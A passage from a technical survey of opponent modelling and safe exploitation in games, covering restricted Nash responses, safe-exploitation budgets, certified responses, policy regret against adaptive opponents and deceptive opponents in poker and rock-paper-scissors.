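The agents in the table learned from the rewards of three steps at a time. When they learned from one step at a time, training was less stable and the ordinary DQN often ended up with a poor policy. The advantage then ranged from 0.52 to 1.50 pieces of food, even after Petran and Edelkamp excluded a run in which the ordinary DQN failed completely. An advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 remained when the map was set to zero. Much of the benefit in these cases therefore came from more stable training rather than from predicting the opponent during play.

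Predictions also helped less when food was plentiful or the agent had other information. On a second map with the food close together, the advantage over a successfully trained DQN was at most 0.23 against the training opponent. Giving both agents a map of estimated food and opponent positions reduced the advantage from 0.96 to 0.04 on the first map in thin fog.

Several of these estimates are uncertain because each setup had only three training runs. Against the new food-seeker in thick fog, for example, the advantage of 0.31 had a standard deviation of 0.31. The transformer uses up to 50 past observations that the ordinary DQN doesn't receive. A DQN with the same memory but no opponent predictions would show how much of the benefit came from memory alone.

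### Knowing the opponent's program

An opponent model might fail to help because it is inaccurate, or because even perfect information about the opponent would help little. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by giving some agents the opponent's actual program.

In the first part of the study, language models watch a hidden program play and try to write a copy of it. They can also write opponents to test how the hidden program reacts. Across 75 programs in five games, twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starter program and the hidden one. Writing test opponents improved the copies in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the gains were usually small and occurred mainly with the stronger models.

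In the second part, five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs in four games. Each model had five rounds of 30 simulated games against an opponent and could revise its program after every round. In the "blind" condition, a model received only the rules and the results of its own games. In the other two conditions, it also received either a copy from the first part or the opponent's real program. Each model's average win rate was lowest in the blind condition, higher with the copy and highest with the real program. An imperfect opponent model was therefore useful, although Rahmani and colleagues had picked the opponents whose copies were most accurate.

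How long the benefit lasted depended on the model. GPT-5 gained a lot from seeing the opponent's real program in the first round, but its blind version caught up in later rounds by learning from its results. For weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the benefit lasted because their blind versions barely improved. Much stronger models have since appeared, and they may need the opponent's program even less.

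Rahmani and colleagues also found that each model tended to gain most against the opponents it had beaten least often when blind. For the real program, the correlations between blind win rate and gain ranged from −0.41 to −0.81. But the gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so bad luck in the blind games raises the apparent gain, and some negative correlation would appear even if the program were useless. A high blind win rate also leaves less room for improvement.

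### Gaps in the test designs

Kuhn poker is a very small test. As Kuhn pointed out, it has only thirty possible plays, from six deals and five betting sequences. Its small size lets researchers calculate exact best responses, but its opponents are so simple that an embedding has almost nothing to compress. Success in Kuhn poker is therefore weak evidence that an embedding could represent an opponent in football or full-scale poker.

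Many tests also draw their opponents at random. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) does this in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and goofspiel, though it also includes equilibrium opponents. Random opponents have many weaknesses and don't try to lure an agent into exploitable play, so tests against them show how much reward an agent gives up by playing conservatively but rarely show the losses this prevents.

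*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for a live competition involving bargaining and persuasion. The agent's caution appeared to be a disadvantage in simulated tests, but it protected the agent from deceptive opponents in the competition. Its designers found that policies optimal under their assumptions often lost to opponents whose behaviour they hadn't anticipated.

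Some contest opponents were erratic or reversed their earlier trends, so their first few moves were unreliable evidence. The designers therefore made the agent change its beliefs less after early observations. In a test with a rational opponent that matched none of the agent's listed types, this change reduced the average error after three consistent observations from 0.053 to 0.023.

The timing of changes can also make a test easier. Ma and colleagues changed the Overcooked partner between episodes, and one of Murgoci and colleagues' Kuhn poker opponents alternates between two fixed policies every 50 hands. In such tests, an agent that updates its model only between episodes loses little by waiting. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, includes opponents that change strategy after one or two encounters within an episode, and some of these opponents give no early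 sign of whether they will change. GSCU, as Ma and colleagues ran it, could not update its opponent model until an episode ended.

Tests against opponents that learn during a match are even rarer. Fu and colleagues include such opponents in their adaptive setting, but the three 2026 studies don't. Ganzfried leaves changing opponents to future work. A conservative option should be most valuable against an opponent that is learning to exploit the agent, but neither Ma and colleagues nor the 2026 studies compare GSCU's bandit with purely greedy play against such an opponent.

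## Ways to exploit an opponent while limiting possible losses

GSCU chooses between two complete policies, one that relies on the opponent model and one that does not use it. An agent can instead compute a single policy that earns a fair amount if the model is right and loses only a limited amount if it is wrong. Other methods limit the losses directly, for example by letting the agent risk only what it has already gained.

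### Blending the model with the worst case

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response. They imagine a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can do anything the rest of the time. The agent's equilibrium policy π in this game maximises

p · J(π, σ_model) + (1 − p) · min over σ of J(π, σ),

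where σ_model is the opponent policy that the model predicts. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

Suppose the model in rock-paper-scissors predicts 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The solution then takes one of three forms.

| p | Agent's policy | Reward if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
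| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two thirds of the reward with one third of the exploitability. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between uniform play and always playing paper has the same exploitability, 0.333, but earns only 0.083, because it still plays scissors in two games out of nine.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model. If one could, it would also score higher on the formula above. However, the agent chooses p, not the exploitability, so it must solve the modified game to find out how much it could lose.

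They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and computed the policies in a simplified version of the game. They typically modelled each opponent from 5 million observed hands, and set p so that the response's exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. The table shows winnings against the program each response was designed to beat.

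| Opponent | Best response to model | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 |

The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. Even A60, a weak program, beat all six best responses designed for other opponents. Averaged over eight opponents, the seven best responses scored between −148 and 3, while the restricted responses scored between 43 and 78. The restricted responses gained a lot against their targets without doing much worse overall than the near-equilibrium policy, which averaged 56.

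Johanson and colleagues also let a bandit algorithm choose among four responses during 1,000-hand matches. With restricted responses to choose from, the agent won more against two unfamiliar programs than the near-equilibrium policy did, but with best responses it did poorly against both. A bandit like GSCU's may therefore benefit from a less extreme greedy option, especially against opponents outside the training set.

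### How far to trust an uncertain belief

Matching pennies has only two moves, so the agent cannot do better than a weighted coin toss between the safe policy and the best response. When the agent trusts its belief with probability λ, the limits are a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ. Li and colleagues show that these limits also apply to other games that favour neither player and have payoffs between −1 and 1.

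They prove that some games allow nothing better than the coin toss, but rock-paper-scissors does. With λ = 2/3, the coin toss has a missed opportunity of 1/3 and a risk of 5/3. If the agent instead plays the most profitable policy with exploitability of at most 1/3, its missed opportunity is still 1/3, but its risk falls to 4/3.

In games with many steps, Li and colleagues' policy gives each action two values, one against the predicted opponent and one against a worst-case opponent, and averages them with weights λ and 1 − λ. Simulations of a guard protecting elephants from six types of poacher, based on recorded elephant movements, illustrate the trade-off between exploiting the predicted opponent and limiting losses in the worst case.

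The theoretical guarantee for these longer games is too loose to be useful when future rewards count heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can fall more than 20 short of the best response, yet the theorem's limit on the risk is always above 100. Li and colleagues leave the case of beliefs that change over time for future work.

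### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent whose policy has exploitability 1/3 could lose 333 points over 1,000 games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) avoids such losses by letting the agent risk only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. These gains must start with a "gift", a mistake that lowers the opponent's payoff even when the agent plays an equilibrium policy.

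Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because uniform play averages 0 against every move. Suppose we add a fourth move, "pass", which loses a third of a point to each of the other moves and ties with itself. Passing is then a gift of a third of a point to a player who chooses uniformly among rock, paper and scissors.

The agent starts with a budget k of 0. In each game, it plays the policy that earns the most against its opponent model among those with exploitability of at most k. It then updates the budget:

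k becomes k + J(π, b) − v,

where b is the opponent's actual move and v the minimax value, which is 0 here. J(π, b) is the average payoff of the agent's policy against that move, so a lucky win adds nothing. The table follows an agent whose model predicts rock twice as often as paper or scissors.

| Game | Budget before | Agent's policy | Opponent's move | Average payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
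| 1 | 0 | Uniform | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Uniform | Pass | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | Rock | +2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Uniform | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The budget can never become negative, because a policy's average loss cannot exceed its exploitability. The agent's expected total therefore never falls below what the minimax value guarantees, even if the opponent has been setting a trap.

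The drawback is that an opponent can play badly without ever giving the agent a budget. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the agent would play uniformly at random forever against someone who always chooses rock. It would also stay with equilibrium play in Ma and colleagues' Kuhn poker tests, where such play gained nothing from the opponents' mistakes, so it would have done even worse than GSCU. *Best of Both Worlds* notes that Ganzfried and Sandholm give no theoretical guarantee of how much the agent will win.

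Hidden cards make gifts harder to count. In Kuhn poker, folding a king to a bet is a gift, but folding a jack is not. If the agent never sees the folded card, it has to assume the fold was not a gift to keep its guarantee.

The method also requires an equilibrium policy. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, programs for no-limit Texas hold'em have to compute this policy in a simplified version of the game. The policy is only an approximate equilibrium in the full game, so the agent may be exploitable even before it takes any deliberate risk.

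### Searching for a safe response during play

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method solves an optimisation problem over the whole game in every round. A restricted Nash response also covers the whole game, and the agent must recompute it whenever the opponent model changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a faster method called Safe Exploitation Search.

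The agent starts with a "blueprint", a policy computed in advance for the whole game. During play, it recomputes only the part of the policy that covers the rest of the current game. For each hand j that the opponent might hold, let g_j be the amount by which a new policy reduces the most the opponent can earn from that point, compared with its value under the blueprint. The search maximises

w · Σ_j q_j g_j + (1 − w) · min over j of g_j,

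where q_j is the estimated probability of hand j and w is the weight on exploitation.

For example, suppose the agent believes the opponent has a weak hand with probability 0.8 and a strong one with probability 0.2. A cautious policy reduces the opponent's earnings by 0.2 with either hand. A bolder policy reduces them by 1 if the hand is weak but increases them by 1.5 if it is strong. The bolder policy achieves a larger average reduction, 0.5 against 0.2, but its worst case is much worse. The search chooses it only if w is above 0.85.

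The search uses the opponent model to estimate which hands the opponent may hold, but assumes that the opponent will play as well as possible from then on. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that also relies on the model's predictions of later actions, using the same slightly inaccurate opponent model for both.

| Weight on exploitation | Winnings, hands only | Winnings, hands and actions | Exploitability, hands only | Exploitability, hands and actions |
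|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 28 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | −27.2 | 42 | 134 |
| 1 | 3.3 | −88.9 | 55 | 981 |

The agent was safer and won more when it relied less on the model. The gain over not exploiting at all was small, at most about 1.

Liu and colleagues' limit on exploitability has two parts. One is the exploitability of the best policy that matches the blueprint outside the recomputed parts of the game. The other is at most

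2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)w),

where Δ measures how inaccurate the blueprint's values are, and τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated hand probabilities and those at equilibrium. If the agent thinks a hand is twice as likely as it would be at equilibrium, τ is at least 1. With τ = 1, a weight of 0.2 raises the limit from 2Δ to 5Δ, and from a weight of 1/3 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents who seem to play very differently from equilibrium, although they may offer the most to exploit.

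In Flop Hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, Safe Exploitation Search used about 10 seconds of processor time per round. A restricted Nash response could not converge in that time. With about 190 seconds, it won amounts similar to Safe Exploitation Search but was much more exploitable.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that Safe Exploitation Search may not always be safe or increase profits. It proposes instead a standard called "adaptation safety", which requires that exploiting an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be. This standard is easier to satisfy in large games, where even a policy that ignores the opponent is usually somewhat exploitable.

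### Checking a policy before playing it

A guarantee that depends on an accurate opponent model is least reliable when the opponent is unfamiliar or has just changed. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, therefore calculate the exploitability of every new policy before the agent plays it. Their method, CS-RNR, works as follows:

1. The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and calculates a confidence interval for the frequency of each action. The intervals are wide enough to allow for repeated checks during a match.
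2. It flags an action if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious opponent model, using the end of each flagged interval that is closest to equilibrium.
4. It computes a form of restricted Nash response to this model, and tries higher values of p if the current one is within its budget.
5. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response and rejects any response that exceeds the budget.

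Suppose an equilibrium player folds 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the agent has observed the opponent folding 60% of the time, with an interval from 45% to 75%. The agent flags the difference because the lower end of the interval is above the 40% threshold. It then assumes that the opponent folds 45% of the time rather than 60%.

With a budget of ε, the agent's expected result in every hand is at most ε below the minimax value, apart from a small numerical error. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's policy and has deliberately misled the agent. An inaccurate model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected result below this limit.

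*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* presents an earlier method that uses a set of policies that probably includes the opponent's real one. With high probability, the method keeps the expected payoff above the minimax value. But this protection depends on the set including the opponent's real policy, whereas CS-RNR limits losses against every possible opponent.

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Half the opponents made one or two obvious blunders, and the other half made small errors throughout. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

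| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The coin toss was nearly 14 times as exploitable as CS-RNR, although both modelled the opponent in the same way. Like the coin toss, GSCU switches between complete policies, so if it plays greedily half the time, it may take on up to half the exploitability of its greedy policy.

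CS-RNR gained only 18% of what a true best response would have, and it profited against only 13 of the 24 opponents. It also gained little more than a fixed p of 0.5, which happened to stay within the same budget. The certificate mainly helps by preventing a bad choice of p, such as the fixed p of 0.7 that produced an exploitability of 0.248 in a smaller comparison.

Li and Huang then tried to trick the agent. One opponent showed a large weakness until the agent started exploiting it, then switched to a best response. Unlike most scripted changes, this switch depended on the agent's own behaviour. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand against this opponent, while a version without a budget lost 1.25.

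Confirming small errors takes many observations. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations in that group of situations, but 800 hands supply only tens per group. In tests with longer matches, CS-RNR had begun exploiting one of the 12 opponents with widespread small errors by 800 hands, five by 2,400 and seven by 5,000. The intervals also assume that the opponent's policy is fixed. If the policy changes, old counts can hide new weaknesses, although the limit on losses still applies.

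### Learning safely about hidden cards

More data does not always correct an opponent model in poker. If the agent counts only hands in which the players show their cards, its confidence intervals can narrow around the wrong frequencies. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, Guo (2026) studies how an agent can get the missing information without giving up its worst-case guarantee.

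Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker wants to know how often the opponent folds a queen to a bet. Under the equilibrium policy that always checks, the opponent never faces a bet. Another equilibrium policy bets every king and a third of jacks, so the opponent faces a bet while holding a queen in 2/9 of all hands. Both policies guarantee an average of −1/18 per hand, so the first player can learn more without lowering its guarantee.

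The agent can work out how often the opponent folds without seeing the folded cards, because it knows the probability of each deal and sees every queen the opponent calls with. If the opponent holds a queen when facing a bet in 6/27 of all hands and calls in 2/27, it must fold in the other 4/27, or two thirds of the time.

Guo defines safe observation capacity as the highest rate at which the agent can bring about a particular situation while keeping its worst-case value above a chosen limit. The rate counts only the agent's actions and the deal, not the opponent's choices. In the Kuhn poker example, the capacity is 2/9 with no loss of safety. Always betting would raise the rate to 1/3 but make the agent exploitable.

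In some situations, the capacity is zero unless the agent accepts some risk. As the agent accepts more risk, capacity rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the agent may gain much of the available information by accepting only a small risk.

Under certain conditions, the number of hands the agent needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (κcε²),

where κ is the capacity, c is the probability that the opponent makes the choices needed to reach the situation and then doesn't fold, and ε is the acceptable error in the estimate. If κ is 2/9, c is 1/3 and ε is 0.05, this comes to 5,400 hands before constants and logarithms. That is far more than the 100 hands in each of Ma and colleagues' matches.

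In Guo's experiments with a million hands, safe probing raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692 against a player who folded too often in the last betting round. The analysis assumes that this player's policy stays fixed. If the opponent changes every few hundred hands, the agent may never learn its policy in this much detail, even with a perfectly efficient method.

### Keeping regret against a safe policy constant

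The algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* needs no opponent model. It achieves constant regret against a safe policy and roughly √T regret against the best policy. In 2015, Tor Lattimore proved that no algorithm can achieve both if the safe policy always takes the same action and the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes.

Suppose the safe action earns 0.5 per round and another earns 0.4. Each time the agent tries the other action, it loses 0.1 compared with playing safe, so an agent that may lose only 1 point in total can try it ten times on average, however long the match lasts. If the other action later starts earning 0.6, an agent that spreads ten trials over a million rounds will probably miss the change.

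The problem disappears if the safe policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability δ. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent playing uniformly chooses each move a third of the time, so it learns about every move while playing safely. In GSCU, however, the conservative policy is a single option for the bandit. If the bandit learns only from the rewards of the option it plays, it cannot have constant regret against conservative play and still be guaranteed to compete with greedy play.

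The algorithm plays a mixture, with weight λ on a learning algorithm similar to EXP3 and 1 − λ on the safe policy. It sets

R = √(2T ln A) / δ,

where A is the number of actions, and starts with λ = 1/R. When the safe policy appears to have fallen more than 2R behind the best fixed policy, the algorithm doubles λ and restarts the learner.

With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, the agent can fall at most 1 point behind the safe policy in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. It leaves each phase only after getting at least that far ahead, so its total loss never exceeds 1. For example, it enters the fourth phase at least 7 points ahead and can lose at most 8 during it. Like Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent, it uses earlier gains to cover larger risks, but it doesn't need gifts to start gaining because it can risk a small amount from the beginning.

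This caution makes the agent slow to exploit opponents. For 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, R is about 141, so the agent starts with only 0.7% of its weight on the learner. Against an opponent that always plays rock, that weight takes about 560 games to double to 1.4%. The paper also proves that some slowness is unavoidable. Any agent with constant regret against the safe policy has, in some cases, regret of at least the order of √(T/δ) against the best policy. The paper's algorithm guarantees regret of roughly √T/δ.

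The experiments use Kuhn poker, where the equilibrium policy never takes certain actions. The algorithm therefore leaves those actions out. This raises δ to 1/3, but the agent can then compete only with responses that use the remaining actions. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent faced one player who always bet with a jack, another who bet or called only with a king or queen, and a third who played at random 20% of the time.

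Against the first two opponents, the new algorithm earned about as much as equilibrium play at first, then began exploiting them almost as well as an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner started sooner but lost money while learning. Equilibrium play gained nothing from the opponent who always bet with a jack. Against the third opponent, the new algorithm did only slightly better than equilibrium play. All three opponents had fixed policies, so the experiments show how quickly the algorithm can start exploiting an opponent but not how well it adapts when an opponent changes policy.

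*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, which also shifts weight gradually from a safe policy to a learner. It works for matches of unknown length, and any policy can serve as the safe one. However, the agent must find out after each round what every option would have earned. This is easy in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent's move reveals all three results, but usually impossible in poker.

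Regret against the safe policy over T rounds grows at most in proportion to (log T)². Ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than √T only after about 5,500 rounds. It holds in any environment, but the guarantee against the best fixed policy also requires that the opponent doesn't react too strongly to the agent's past choices, which rules out programs like Copybot.

If each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution and one option is clearly best, COMPASS-Hedge's regret is much lower and grows only with powers of log T. Hu and colleagues tested it in a zero-sum game and on ten years of share prices. On the share prices, it performed close to a market index, its safe option, and came closer to matching the best single share than standard learning algorithms did.

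### How these methods compare with GSCU

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors and predicts that its opponent will play rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The table shows the most each method could lose on average against any opponent, and its expected winnings if the prediction is right. EXP3 stands in for GSCU's bandit and chooses between uniform play and always playing paper.

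| Method | Largest expected loss | Expected winnings if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| EXP3 choosing between two policies | 195 | At least 55 |
| Restricted Nash response with p = 0.75 | 333 | 167 |
| Certified response with a budget of 0.15 per game | 150 | At most 75 |
| Risking only gains from gifts | 0 | 0 |
| Constant regret against uniform play | 2 | Less than 2 |

Rock-paper-scissors is an unfavourable example for the last two methods, because it has no gifts and 1,000 games are too few for the learner to gain much weight. A certified agent's possible loss grows in proportion to the number of games, while EXP3's limit grows with the square root of that number, so EXP3 has the lower limit on total loss after about 1,700 games. However, EXP3 doesn't limit the loss in a single game, where the greedy policy may be completely wrong.

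The methods also differ in what they need beforehand. GSCU needs a set of training opponents and a conservative policy, but it doesn't require solving the game. Restricted Nash responses need an opponent model and must be recomputed whenever that model changes. CS-RNR doesn't need training opponents, but it needs an equilibrium policy and a game small enough for exact best responses to be calculated. The algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* needs only a suitable safe policy and the length of the match.

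These requirements limit the size of the games. Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ states, so Johanson and colleagues had to solve a simplified version with 6.45 billion states. Li and Huang's largest version of Leduc hold'em has 780 distinct decision situations. Checking a policy in that game takes about 12 milliseconds, but computing one takes 35 seconds.

GSCU can run in predator-prey, where movement is continuous and the possible situations cannot all be listed. But a neural network's exploitability in such a game can only be estimated, by training an opponent to attack the network, so the hard limit on losses that CS-RNR provides would become an estimate too.

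## Opponents that react, and games that are not purely competitive

EXP3's guarantee compares the agent's reward with what the best single option would have earned against the same opponent moves. If the opponent reacts to the agent's play, another option would have led to different moves, so the comparison can favour the wrong behaviour.

### Why ordinary regret misleads

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

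Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 300. One that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

Ordinary regret wrongly ranks the defector above the cooperator. Tit-for-tat cooperates with the cooperator in every round. If those moves are held fixed, defecting every time would have earned 500, so the cooperator has a regret of 200. The defector faces one cooperation and 99 defections, and has zero regret because defecting is the best reply to all of them.

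| Agent's policy | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Policy regret, in the last column, compares the agent with what each fixed option would have earned once tit-for-tat had reacted to it.

Two learners that both keep their ordinary regret low can do badly together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, their average play can only converge to mutual defection, as Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. With the payoffs in the paper's example, each player then earns 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players would each earn 0.6.

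An algorithm can reduce its regret by making the alternatives look worse, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) observe in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into making every option worthless in the next round. An agent that keeps choosing this action earns almost nothing but has almost no regret, because no other option would have earned anything in those rounds either.

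### Policy regret and the opponent's memory

Write r_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the reward in round t after the agent's choices x₁ to x_t. Policy regret over T rounds is

max over y of Σ_t r_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ_t r_t(x₁, …, x_t)].

The first sum is what the agent would have earned if it had chosen y in every round. Ordinary regret replaces it with the sum of r_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), which changes only the latest choice.

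Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret, meaning regret that becomes negligible per round in long matches, against an opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent sets all later rewards according to the agent's first choice. With two options, the agent must start with one of them at least half the time. If the agent starts with that option, every later reward is 0, and otherwise every later reward is 1. On average, the agent therefore loses at least half of the later rewards it could have earned, and nothing it does after the first round can help. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both options always give the same reward.

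If the opponent remembers only the agent's last m choices, a mistake stops affecting the opponent's choices after m rounds. The agent can then group the rounds into blocks, play the same option throughout each block, and give its bandit algorithm only the block's average reward. The table shows the average reward per round against tit-for-tat in blocks of five.

| Agent's previous block | Cooperates in this block | Defects in this block |
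|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Defected | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Cooperation now earns more in both rows, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn to cooperate.

If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J choices is at most R(J), then with blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, its policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. For EXP3, the best block length grows as T^(1/3) and the bound as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. With two options, rewards between 0 and 1, and an opponent that remembers one round, the bound is about 425 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.4 per round, and falls to about 0.04 per round after a million. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) cites a later lower bound showing that no bandit algorithm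 can improve on the T^(2/3) rate.

### Switching between greedy and conservative play

For a bandit like GSCU's, part of the ordinary regret guarantee still holds in two-player zero-sum games. Equilibrium play earns at least the minimax value however the opponent reacts, so if the conservative option is an equilibrium policy, low ordinary regret keeps the agent's average reward close to that value or above it.

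But the agent may never discover that sustained greedy play earns more. Suppose conservative play earns 0.5 per episode. Greedy play earns 0.4 at first, but 0.8 once the opponent has faced it in three consecutive episodes and stops resisting. If a bandit starts by choosing each policy half the time, only one in eight of its greedy episodes will follow three other greedy ones. Greedy play then averages 0.45, so the bandit shifts towards conservative play. If the bandit instead chose a policy for ten episodes at a time, greedy play would average at least 0.68, and the bandit could learn to prefer it.

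Using blocks also means the bandit chooses less often. A match of 100 hands has only ten blocks of ten hands, far too few for EXP3's guarantee to be useful.

The greedy policy also depends on the posterior, so an early choice changes what the agent observes, which affects its later greedy play and the opponent's reactions to that play. Liu and colleagues similarly note that in repeated games, one early change can influence play long after every player has forgotten it. The batching theorem therefore doesn't directly cover GSCU, even if the opponent has a short memory.

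### When learning is possible in Markov games

In a game with many states, an opponent can react within an episode as well as between episodes. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* shows that this makes even ordinary regret hard to control. An opponent that remembers the episode so far can act as a hidden part of the environment, with its moves determining the next state. If the agent sees only the opponent's actions, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, even if the opponent uses the same history-dependent policy throughout.

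The problem becomes easier if the opponent reveals its full policy after every episode. The agent's regret over K episodes, measured against policies that depend only on the current state and step, can then grow as √K. But Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that this information isn't enough to solve the problem of policy regret, because the agent also needs to know how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

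Some research studies opponents that choose a policy for each episode in response to the agent's recent policies. Even if the opponent's memory is limited, the agent can't learn efficiently when the opponent's way of responding can change over time. Fixing the way it responds isn't enough either, because the opponent may react completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the agent has to try every policy. With four states, two actions and five steps, there are already 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies.

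Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is "consistent", meaning that its behaviour at a given state and step depends only on what the agent's recent policies do there. If the opponent reacts only to the current policy, the agent in the example above has just 40 responses to learn, one for each combination of state, step and action. Policy regret then grows as √T over T episodes. Against opponents with longer memories, the agent repeats each exploratory policy for m − 1 episodes before it starts collecting data.

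These algorithms are not yet practical, because they search through every possible policy. Consistency is also a strong assumption. An opponent that plans ahead bases its move partly on what it expects the agent to do in later states, so even an exact best response can be inconsistent.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, assumes instead that a small change in how the agent's policy looks to the opponent causes only a small change in the opponent's response. This condition also covers games where each side sees only part of the state. Policy regret again grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The agent keeps each policy for a long stretch but abandons it as soon as the data contradict the model behind it. The smoothness condition rules out exact best responders, which may switch from rock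 to scissors after a tiny change in how often the agent plays each move.

A single fixed policy is also a modest benchmark for the agent, since a policy that changes over time might do better. Liu and colleagues allow the benchmark policy to change and prove that low regret is then impossible unless it changes slowly and both it and the opponent have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because a player can preserve older information by encoding it in its own moves. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially.

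### Deceptive opponents

An opponent can also deliberately influence the agent. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies players who mislead opponents that learn from counts of past moves. It compares the payoff from deception with the most a player could earn by announcing a fixed mixed strategy (a set of move probabilities) and sticking to it. In rock-paper-scissors, no announced strategy can guarantee more than 0, but a player who knows its opponent uses fictitious play can keep the same counts, predict each response and win every game.

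In Kuhn poker, a deceptive opponent can set a slower trap by folding every queen to a bet at first. Folding this way doesn't lower its expected winnings while the agent follows an equilibrium policy. Once the agent starts bluffing with every jack, the opponent switches to calling with every queen.

Bluffing is profitable only while the opponent folds more than two thirds of its queens. An agent that counts every fold since the start will therefore keep bluffing until it has seen half as many calls as folds. If it saw 30 folds before it started bluffing, this takes 15 calls, or about 90 hands, and the agent loses about 30 chips compared with equilibrium play.

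Forgetting old observations limits the loss from each trap. If the agent counted only the last ten queens, it would stop bluffing after four calls and lose about 8 chips, although the opponent could then set the trap again. A bandit would add little protection. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and a choice before every hand, EXP3 would need about 240 hands of such losses to give conservative play 2.7 times the weight of greedy play, and by then even the agent that counts all observations would have corrected its model.

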